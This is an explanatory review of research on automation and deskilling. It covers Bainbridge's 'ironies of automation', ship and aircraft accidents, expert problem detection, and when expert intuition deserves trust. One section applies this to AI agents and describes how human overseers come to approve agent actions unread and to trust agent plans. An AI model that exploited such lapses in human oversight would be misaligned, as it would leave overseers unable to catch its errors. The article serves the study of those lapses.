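# Apprenticeship and expertise as safeguards when automated systems fail: what research on deskilling shows

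## The argument that skilled people are a safeguard

Automation gives machines work that people used to do, such as steering a ship, keeping a chemical process at the right temperature or searching a medical image for growths. Organisations often keep a person beside the machine to notice when it goes wrong and take over if necessary. This depends on the person's skill. Since the early 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued that automation can itself weaken that skill. This is commonly called deskilling, a term that can mean either that workers lose skill or that their jobs require less of it when a machine or a new division of labour takes over tasks. The question has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because many rules for its use rely on a human reviewer.

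The grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* shows what the reviewer's job can involve. On June 10, 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes after it left port, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver had separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and so ignores drift. The autopilot could not detect the switch and kept steering by the estimate. Wind and sea pushed the ship more than 17 miles off course, and it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation*, a letter from the American accident investigators to the US Coast Guard, put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

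The officers on watch had several chances to catch the error. At about seven in the evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. He did not confirm it by eye because the console display led him to think he didn't need to. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck 17 miles to the west. The second officer, on the next watch, looked for the next buoy in the lanes and did not see it, but told the master that he had. The missing buoy was a negative cue, an expected event or item whose absence is a sign of trouble. Lookouts then reported lights that did not belong there and blue and white water ahead. He took no action, although the ship carried a second positioning system, Loran-C, that he knew to be accurate in the area. The investigators concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

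### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, had described much of this predicament twelve years earlier. *Ironies of Automation* is mainly about process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room, but takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators must also check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call somebody more experienced.

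Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level in very few actions and the output settles smoothly, whereas a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when. An operator who has spent a long time only watching may therefore be a beginner again, yet taking over calls for more skill than usual because something is already wrong. The operator may make the output swing, and will then find it hard to tell whether the fault or their own handling is the cause.

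Taking over from a failed automated system also requires enough knowledge to work out a fault that no procedure covers. Bainbridge argued that a person who only monitors the machine will lack this knowledge, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and because this kind develops only through use, when an operator tries something and sees whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. The operator must also know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

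Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of Bainbridge's day, and she reported some concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If that is right, the human safeguard can change little for years after a plant automates, because the people in the control room learned the work before then. The damage comes later, when operators without that experience replace them.

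Bainbridge thought monitoring was partly impossible, although it looks like the easier duty. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond correction. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only decide whether the results look acceptable, relying on the same human judgement that the computer was there to improve on.

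Even an operator in full practice would have these problems with monitoring. Bainbridge therefore makes one argument about attention and another about skill, and evidence that people monitor poorly does not show that they have lost skills. She did not measure skill loss. She also thought there were limits to what a human safeguard could do. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

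Later accidents have kept Bainbridge's paper in use. In *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute that borrows her title, the retired accident investigator Strauch found 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the paper by November 2016, and matched its predictions to real events. In one, the second mate of a cruise ship saw the automatic steering make larger and larger turns, switched to manual control, and made the turns worse. The ship heeled over by 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had described this kind of swinging. But the mate did not know that the captain and his deputy had changed the steering settings before handing over the watch, so the accident is better evidence about missing information than about faded skill. The same caution applies to many other accidents that seem to support her argument.

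### The argument in five premises

Put in general terms, the case for relying on skilled people, and for worrying about them, runs as follows.

1. Automated systems sometimes fail in ways nobody planned for, and sometimes silently.
2. Experienced people can notice such failures, including omissions.
3. They gain this ability through practice, much of it beside other experts.
4. Automation removes that practice.
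5. So the human check weakens unless somebody deliberately keeps the practice going.

The *Royal Majesty* is a fair example of the first premise. When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, the central console kept showing a position, with no perceptible change in the display. The National Transportation Safety Board added that a systematic analysis of possible failures would probably have exposed the weakness, and that an alarm comparing the ship's two positioning systems might have prevented the accident. An obvious objection to the whole argument, then, is that a second machine may be a better safeguard than a person. The objection is a good one for failures that somebody has already thought of. The case for people rests on the other failures, and nobody can know in advance how many of those there are.

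A famous success supports the second premise. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He judged it a false alarm. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, was that a real attack would have come as a barrage. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual. People often credit such judgements to skilled intuition, meaning fast recognition of a situation from cues learned through practice, often without awareness of them. Petrov did speak of a hunch, but he could state his reasons and had never seen a real nuclear attack to learn from. His case is therefore better evidence that people can catch such errors than of how they learn to. Petrov noticed that expected signs of an attack were missing. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* also had a missing item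 in front of him, but did nothing about it, so Petrov's success doesn't show how often experienced people notice a failure.

The third premise goes further than Bainbridge, who wrote about operators learning from the plant itself, by acting and seeing the result. The claim that much of the learning happens beside other experts comes from research on apprenticeship, which means learning a trade or profession by doing real work, at first its simpler parts, beside more experienced people. Apprentices are supposed to pick up largely tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Working beside others does not guarantee that they will. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* learned the navigation system by reading its manuals, observing the other officers and using it under their supervision. This was something like an apprenticeship, but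 because it took place in routine conditions, he learned how the system behaved when it worked and probably had very little experience of malfunctions.

The fourth premise covers two different losses. One is skill decay, in which a person's skill weakens through lack of practice, as happens to Bainbridge's formerly experienced operator. The other is failure to acquire skill, in which a beginner never develops a skill because the machine does the work that would have taught it, as happens to her later generations. Both count as deskilling in the sense of lost skill in workers. Bainbridge herself used "deskilled" for jobs that automation had reduced to monitoring, and a person in such a job may still be able to do the harder work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead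 of writing them, and who may lose the feel for a strategic omission. Studies of pilots, accountants and doctors have since tested whether such losses occur. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this figure does not measure actual skill loss.

The conclusion is about what *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) calls verification capacity, the ability of an organisation's people to detect a given kind of error without the automated checker. It can be observed by testing unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the automated aid removed. A test with the aid switched on cannot reveal it, because a good aid will hide a reviewer's weakness. The paper treats the capacity as a stock, so future capacity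 is what remains of present capacity plus what new practice and training add. Maintaining it does not by definition require people to keep doing all the old work by hand. Simulators or set exercises might supply the practice, but whether they do is an empirical question. The fifth premise is therefore conditional, and someone who accepts the other four can still deny that automation must weaken the human check.

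### Three ways a human check fails

A person may miss a machine's error because they lost track of the situation, deferred to the machine, or lacked the skill to catch it. Gan and Gan treat these as separate problems, and only the last involves lost or missing competence. Deference often results from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both experts and beginners show this bias.

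All three appear in the loss of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The false readings lasted about a minute at most, but the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly the aircraft by hand while the captain was resting. In less than a minute, their control inputs took it outside the limits within which it could fly. It stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and fell into the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

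The captain came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection. He had not seen what led up to the descent, and the investigators thought it was very difficult for him to diagnose the problem. Bainbridge expected anyone who has to step in suddenly to lack this awareness of the situation. The pilot at the controls probably followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering. The bars vanished and reappeared, and at times they indicated that the nose should go up when it needed to go down. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, the crew is supposed to switch them off.

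Neither copilot had received in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. In this respect, the accident fits failure to acquire skill better than skill decay, because the copilots had no chance to learn the skills in the first place. The BEA also faulted the cockpit because it displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and because the stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed dropped too low, so that lowering the nose, the right response, could set it off again. With so many causes involved, one accident cannot show how much any of them mattered.

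A person's skills can also be weak before automation is involved. Strauch described an airline captain who had failed flight examinations before he qualified and who died in a crash near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. After qualifying, he habitually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches, which hid the problem until a night when he had to control the airspeed himself without being able to see outside. Researchers can show that automation caused poor unaided performance only if they know how well the person performed before using it.

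### The argument applied to AI

A recent version of the argument concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer" and cite Bainbridge as its source. They think agents strengthen the first premise. Designers build agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list every possible failure beforehand, and someone has to judge the agent's actions while it works. This is usually the user, who faces a fast stream of plans, actions and requests for permission and eventually begins to approve them without reading. Extended use then weakens the skills the user would need to object, and people new to a task may never develop them.

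The slogan treats inattention, deference and loss of skill as one problem. A user who approves the fortieth request without reading it has stopped paying attention but may be as skilled as ever. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced software developers who defer to an agent, trusting its plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct once it passes its tests. Such deference could appear in a developer's first week with the tool. Loss of skill is slower. In Bainbridge's account, it happens because people no longer do the work themselves, and overseeing a system does not replace that practice. These problems need different remedies. Fewer and better-timed requests for approval might restore a tired reviewer's attention within a day, but they would not teach a new developer to find a fault in code that an agent had written.

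## How experienced people notice what is missing

People can notice that something is missing only if they expect it to be there. An empty patch of sea meant something to the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* only because he expected to see a buoy there. Experienced people form such expectations by seeing the outcomes of many similar situations. An expectation has to be specific enough for its failure to stand out, and the person then has to treat that failure as a sign of trouble, which the second officer did not do.

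### How an expert comes to suspect a problem

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, studies how people such as nurses and fire commanders make decisions at work. In *Problem detection* (2004), Klein, Pliske and colleagues asked how such people first become concerned that events are taking a bad turn. They reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier studies, many based on interviews with people such as neonatal nurses, weather forecasters and fire commanders, and drew on eight new interviews, five with wildland firefighters and three with surgeons. In such interviews, the researcher takes a person back through a difficult event, builds a timeline and asks what information they had at each decision.

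Memory can distort people's accounts of past incidents, especially once they know how the incident ended. Klein and colleagues therefore treated the accounts as a source of hypotheses rather than as accurate records. They did not count how often each pattern occurred, and most of the incidents they chose had subtle cues, so the collection can suggest how experts notice problems but not how often they miss them. Klein's best-known book, *Sources of Power*, has the same limit. In it, he argues that people in natural settings usually rely on intuition and mental simulation (imagining how events will unfold) rather than formal analysis. Collins points out in a review, *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, that the evidence came from interviews and observation, without any experiments.

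*Problem detection* mainly criticised a model that Cowan, a management researcher, published in 1986. In that model, a person recognises a problem only when small discrepancies between what is happening and what they want to happen add up past a threshold. Klein and colleagues replied that this takes the hardest step for granted, because people in the incidents they reviewed had trouble seeing that something was a discrepancy at all. Klein and colleagues also thought that people detect problems more by comparing events with what they expect than with what they want.

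In one incident, an experienced nurse supervising a trainee near the end of orientation walked past an infant whose colour looked wrong. His skin was mottled and his belly slightly rounded. She then found that a heel prick from several minutes earlier was still bleeding and that his temperature had dropped over four readings. The trainee had thought he seemed sleepy and had responded to the falling temperature by turning up the heat in the incubator. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics immediately. The infant was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

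The trainee had compared the infant's temperature with the target and tried to correct it. She saw a discrepancy of the kind Cowan described, but she took it to mean that the infant was cold. The experienced nurse saw the same numbers as part of an illness she knew. Klein and colleagues call such an interpretation a frame, meaning a story or pattern that accounts for the facts a person has and guides the search for more. The frame also determines which facts are relevant, which is why they call their account the data/frame model. They thought the trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin, but she lacked another interpretation of the infant's condition that would have made the mottling important.

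In this account, detecting a problem means beginning to doubt the current frame. A glaring contradiction can cause this doubt. In one naval exercise, a commander thought six approaching aircraft were the start of a raid, but changed his mind when more than 30 others appeared from a different direction. Subtle cues are harder to explain, because some look significant only to a person who is already worried, yet these cues start the worry. Klein and colleagues accepted this circularity and suggested that noticing a subtle cue and reinterpreting the situation may be a single act.

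That is plausible as a description, but it makes the theory hard to test. If catching a cue always counts as reinterpretation and missing one always counts as a failure to reinterpret, no incident could contradict the theory. The nurse's story might even fit Cowan's model, since she had gathered several signs before she called the doctor. Klein and colleagues answer that she sensed trouble at first glance, but their evidence is her memory of that glance, which she described after she knew the diagnosis.

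### Reading an absence

The clearest negative cue in their collection comes from the 1991 Gulf War. A US naval commander aboard a cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet, an anti-ship missile, in his general direction. He prepared his crew to defend the ship, but noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. If the report were true, they should all have been detecting the missile and alerting each other. He correctly decided that the report was probably wrong, and turned most of his attention to other matters while keeping up a defensive posture.

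The silence was evidence because the commander knew what the other ships would do if the missile were real. It would have meant much less if a radio fault had cut him off from them. To interpret a missing signal, a person has to know how it would normally arrive and whether it still could. Klein and colleagues make a similar point about instruments, citing research on nuclear power plants, where some equipment is always out of order and cannot be repaired until a shutdown. Operators have to keep these faults in mind to interpret the control room displays. On the *Royal Majesty*, the absence of a warning was not evidence that the ship was on course, because the autopilot could not detect that the GPS receiver had lost its signal.

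Klein and the psychologist Robert Hoffman had argued more broadly in *Seeing the Invisible*, a 1993 book chapter, that experts perceive things that are not in front of them, including whether a situation is typical, what is missing from it, how it came about and where it is likely to go. In the infant's case, for example, all four temperature readings were on the chart, and the trainee had noticed the drop. But she did not see it as the course of an illness, so she had no reason to ask what would happen next.

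### Experiments on missing things

In laboratory experiments, both animals and people find it harder to learn from the absence of a cue than from its presence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons with two displays that differed only in a single mark. The birds learned to tell the displays apart when pecking the one with the mark brought food, but they had great difficulty when the one without it did, although the mark was just as informative. Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported a similar asymmetry in human adults in 1980. These experiments suggest that years on the job may not automatically teach people to notice what is missing, and that a trainee may need somebody to point it out. Because the experiments are about learning, they do not show that experts will fail to use such a cue once they have learned it.

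*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested whether people notice gaps in a list of possible causes. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The one in the study showed why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches removed. A person who allowed for the missing causes would add those causes' share of failures to "all other problems".

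*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for students and for professional car mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much of the missing share people moved to "other".

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other" if people had fully allowed for the gap | Part of the missing share moved |
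|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, but their figures show a larger advantage for experience than that suggests. With the same branches missing, the mechanics allowed for less than half of the missing share (41%), but the students allowed for only 16%. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparison rests on just 29 mechanics, 13 of whom saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

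Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this result. People might not think of the missing causes, they might file them under one of the remaining headings, or they might trust the tree because it seems to come from a credible source. The evidence suggested that failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that confusion over the headings sometimes made the problem worse. If that is right, a ready-made list can keep knowledgeable people from thinking of things they already know, which matters to anyone who reviews a machine-generated list of risks. The task differed from real repair work, however. The researchers asked for percentages and did not ask anybody what was missing, and a mechanic working on a car that wouldn't start might have thought of the starter at once.

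Researchers have tested whether football experts notice when an expected event is missing. In *Seeing the unseen?*, Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues (2016) showed clips of a match to 42 students with no interest in the game, 16 amateur players and 18 international referees, two of whom were retired and later excluded. From some clips they cut the moment when a player kicked or threw the ball, a gap of no more than four frames. The clip then continued either with a scene that followed from the kick or throw, such as the ball in flight, or with an unrelated scene. Afterwards, participants looked at still pictures and said whether each had been in the clip.

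When a clip left out a kick or throw but continued with a scene that fitted it, people reported seeing the missing action about as often as when the clip really included it. They made this mistake less often when an unrelated scene followed. The referees and players recognised the other pictures better than the students did, but they were no less likely to make this mistake. The data were about five times as likely if expertise made no difference to the effect as if it did.

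A warning did not remove the problem. In a second experiment, Brockhoff and colleagues warned 32 students that half the clips would lack the moment of contact, and asked them only whether they had seen it. On a scale where zero meant guessing, the students scored 2.75 at telling the two kinds of clip apart when an unrelated scene followed, but 1.44 when the continuation fitted. No referees or players took part, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would help experts more.

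Viewers of these clips expected a kick, so they filled in the missing moment instead of noticing its absence. They correctly inferred from the ball in flight that somebody had kicked it, but the clip had not shown the kick. The missile case was different because no later message made up for the silence. The experiment also gave the referees little chance to use their expertise, because the researchers had deliberately chosen actions that require no knowledge of football. They left open the possibility that experts do better when events are complicated, such as when telling a real foul from a faked fall.

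### Unexpected things in plain view

Experts can also miss something that is there. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to notice something obvious while attending to another task. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* reports an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images) of the lungs for small growths. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last case, but 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

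A gorilla on a scan has no medical meaning, so a radiologist can ignore it with little consequence. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues used medically important abnormalities instead. They asked 50 radiologists to check scans for lung cancer, and the last case also contained a 9.1 cm breast mass and abnormal lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists did no better than less experienced ones.

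Williams and colleagues concluded that expertise does not protect people against this kind of blindness, but they also report that untrained viewers who did the original task missed the gorilla even more often than the radiologists. Both findings could be true if learning to read scans helps at first and further years add little, because comparing radiologists with one another would not show a benefit they all share.

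A change of instructions had a much larger effect than experience. In a follow-up study, Williams and colleagues asked 30 radiologists to search for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the breast mass and 10% the lymph nodes. Klein and colleagues had suspected something similar. They wrote that skilled weather forecasters arrive at work looking for the day's likely trouble, while less skilled ones often just try to make the best estimate. Klein later recommended an active, curious mindset to people who want to notice missing evidence. The critical-thinking writer Tim van Gelder objected that this is little more than another name for being able to notice things. The radiology result is more useful as advice because it identifies something specific to change, namely what people set out to look for.

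Greig, Higham and Nobre, in *Failure to perceive clinical events*, showed 142 volunteers a short video of a simulated cardiac arrest in which several things changed. All but one viewer missed at least one change, and three in four missed the most serious, the disconnection of the patient's oxygen supply. Viewers with more expertise were more likely to notice a given event, yet up to two thirds of the most experienced missed even highly significant ones. Watching a video at home differs from working at a bedside, where a clinician can examine the patient and the equipment but also has more to do.

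### Explaining a problem away

Noticing an anomaly doesn't help if the person then finds a reason to dismiss it. Experienced people know more such reasons, and sometimes the reasons are good. In another of Klein and colleagues' incidents, a nurse received a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky. Large newborns are prone to low blood sugar, and this one seemed to have it. A quick test put the baby's blood sugar somewhere between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 would have called for a proper laboratory test. The nurse did not believe the result, so she repeated the quick test several times and wondered whether the test sticks were faulty or she had used them wrongly. Eventually she asked a laboratory worker who happened to be on the unit to test the baby's blood. The result was 25, which is very low.

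People hope for this kind of check when they put a person beside a machine. But the nurse also kept to her first idea through several contrary readings and kept thinking of reasons to discount them. If the laboratory had found normal blood sugar, the same behaviour would have looked stubborn. She was right to distrust the quick test, but she needed a different test to show that. Repeating the quick test could not have settled the matter if the sticks or her way of using them were at fault.

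The harmful version of this behaviour is fixation, in which a person keeps a mistaken frame despite the evidence against it. Klein and colleagues describe work by De Keyser and Woods on operators in nuclear power plants and steel mills, in both real and simulated emergencies. The operators' first interpretation was usually correct at the time, or at least reasonable given what they knew. They went wrong when the situation changed and they explained away the new evidence. Klein and colleagues thought experts may be more prone to this than beginners because they are better able to explain inconvenient facts. Evidence is even easier to explain away when there is a second fault, because operators can blame all the symptoms on the first.

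People who arrived later often diagnosed these problems correctly. They had the newer evidence from the start and had no earlier interpretation to give up. Someone who arrives late still needs time and a clear account of what has happened, and the captain of Air France flight 447 had neither when he returned to the cockpit.

Fixation is also the best argument against Cowan's threshold, which implies that each discrepancy brings a person closer to seeing the problem. Klein and colleagues proposed that each discrepancy a person explains away instead strengthens their commitment to the frame, until the frame suddenly gives way. They predicted that conclusive evidence will have less effect if it follows a series of minor anomalies, but they did not test this. If they are right, a fault that grows slowly is especially dangerous when the same expert has been watching it from the beginning.

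### Which omissions experience reveals

Experience helps most when something is missing from a sequence that the person knows well. Someone who knows when nearby ships should send messages, or where a buoy should appear on a charted route, can check for them. The gap must also last long enough for someone to notice it before later events seem to fill it. An omission from another person's list is harder to catch, because a list with three causes missing looks like a shorter list. Mechanics looking at a diagram that left out the starting system already knew that cars have one, but they needed something to make them think of it.

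People may be more likely to notice what is missing if they work out what should be there before they see anyone else's answer. Klein and colleagues suspected that people who receive a computer's appraisal of a situation will be slower to detect early signs of trouble than people who have to assess it themselves, and offered this as a hypothesis for others to test.

An expert who notices something may still have to persuade colleagues who do not share the expectation. One nurse in the collection was caring for a very premature infant, at 25 or 26 weeks, who had fine tremors on one side. He was also thrusting his tongue slightly, which looked like an ordinary suck reflex, but she knew that infants at that stage do not normally have one. She thought he was having seizures, and the doctors disagreed. It took her until the third night to convince one of them to order tests, which revealed a severe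 bleed. Her confidence alone could not have shown the doctors whether she was right. In the football experiment, the referees and players were more confident than the students, but just as likely to report a kick that was not in the film.

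## When expert intuition deserves trust

Like the doctors who doubted the nurse, organisations that rely on experienced people to catch a machine's errors must decide whether to act on a hunch before anyone knows the outcome. In 2009, the psychologists Klein and Daniel Kahneman published a joint paper on when to trust such hunches, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had spent much of his career promoting the use of expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition commonly failed. They wrote that they had expected to disagree on many points but agreed most of the time.

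### Decisions by recognition

Klein belongs to the naturalistic decision making school, whose members study how experienced people make real decisions, often in a hurry. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult fires they had commanded. They examined 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. At more than 80% of these points, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew the usual response to it. The researchers had expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them, but found signs of such a comparison at fewer than 12% of the points.

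Klein (2008) sets out the theory that came from these interviews, the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps.

1. The commander matches the situation to a type he knows. This tells him which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
2. He imagines carrying out the usual action in the present case.
3. If he thinks it will work, he does it. If it would almost work, he adjusts it, and if he can't fix it, he considers the next most typical action.
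4. If the situation is unfamiliar, or events violate his expectations, he looks for more information and reassesses.

A negative cue can prompt this last step. The commander looks for an action that will work rather than the best one, because a fire keeps growing while he thinks.

The percentages are based on how commanders remembered making decisions and do not measure how good those decisions were. The officers rarely thought of themselves as choosing between options, so the researchers often had to infer the alternatives. To avoid leading the officers, the researchers first asked about deliberate comparison and pursued other explanations only when an officer could not describe making a comparison. In a 1995 experiment, Klein and three colleagues tested the model's prediction that an experienced person's first idea is usually good enough. They found that the first moves chess players thought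 of were much better than chance.

### Formulas that beat clinicians

Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, studies the mental shortcuts people use and the systematic errors that result. Its distrust of experts goes back to a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the people in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

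Experts are often less accurate than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how that person weighed the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer to the same profile.

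Kahneman and Klein did not conclude that the clinicians were incompetent. Most of these tasks offered only weak and noisy cues, where a formula has an advantage because it can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. No study in this line of research had found clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula used. Klein's school also compares professionals with the best of their peers, while Kahneman's compares them with the best available formula, so a clinician can be better than any trainee and still do worse than the formula.

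Formulas also beat people in highly predictable tasks, such as running automatic trains at an airport, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Kahneman and Klein still wanted people to supervise the formulas, since a change in conditions can make a formula obsolete.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein adopted a definition of intuition by Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse recognizes that an infant is ill in much the same way that a child recognizes a dog, and neither needs to be able to name the cues.

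If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which have a stable relationship to later events or to the results of an action. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain, so a good poker player can learn to recognise a favourable bet despite losing many hands.

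Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. Some sign probably appears before a burning building collapses or an infant's infection becomes obvious, and experienced firefighters and nurses have seen many such cases. But a firefighter may never have had a chance to learn the signs of collapse in a skyscraper where fire has unexpectedly damaged the heat shielding.

Stock pickers have plenty of practice but no valid cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Long-term political forecasters seem to be in the same position. Philip Tetlock studied their predictions for about 15 years and found that highly educated, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

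The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* describes the opposite, a "kind" environment, as one that provides continuous, fast and accurate feedback.

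The two conditions are harder to apply than these examples suggest. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term politics is unpredictable largely because experts kept failing to predict it. If their failure is the evidence that valid cues are missing, the missing cues cannot independently explain the failure. The stock market is a stronger example because there is a separate reason to think it offers no valid cues.

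Meeting both conditions may not be enough either. Kahneman and Klein thought that sufficiently talented people would eventually develop skill where cues are valid and feedback is good. Yet they also mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but gave too much weight to a player's appearance. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* adds that people also need the motivation to do enough structured practice. The two conditions are therefore more useful for ruling out trust in someone's intuition than for justifying it.

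### Why confidence is a poor guide

Experts' confidence does not reliably show whether their intuition is accurate. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

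Kahneman and Klein explain that a correct intuition feels no different from a faulty one. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality, so several weak reports that repeat one another can make a person very confident. They recommend judging an intuition by the environment it concerns and the person's history of learning about that environment.

A person's skill can also vary within one job. In 1992, James Shanteau sorted professions by whether research had found real expertise in them. Livestock judges and test pilots were among those who did well, and stockbrokers and court judges were among those who did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. *Transitive Expert Error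 and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that recognition feels just as quick and certain to experts outside their field as inside it, so they see no need for the careful checking that a beginner would do.

Klein was more optimistic about experts who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors. He observed that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence.

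### How much experts still analyse

Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, gave the best-known account of how intuition develops. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates it with the example of a driver.

| Stage | How the person decides | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that anyone can identify | Changes gear at a set speed |
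| Advanced beginner | Also uses cues learned from examples | Changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Chooses a plan, which determines what matters | Works out that the car is going too fast for a curve, then decides how to slow down |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, but works out what to do | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
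| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Lifts a foot off the accelerator and brakes without deliberating |

Dreyfus concludes that "normally an expert does not calculate". In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers read to him at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This shows that Kaplan could play very well without much conscious analysis, but he was only one player and might have played better with time to think.

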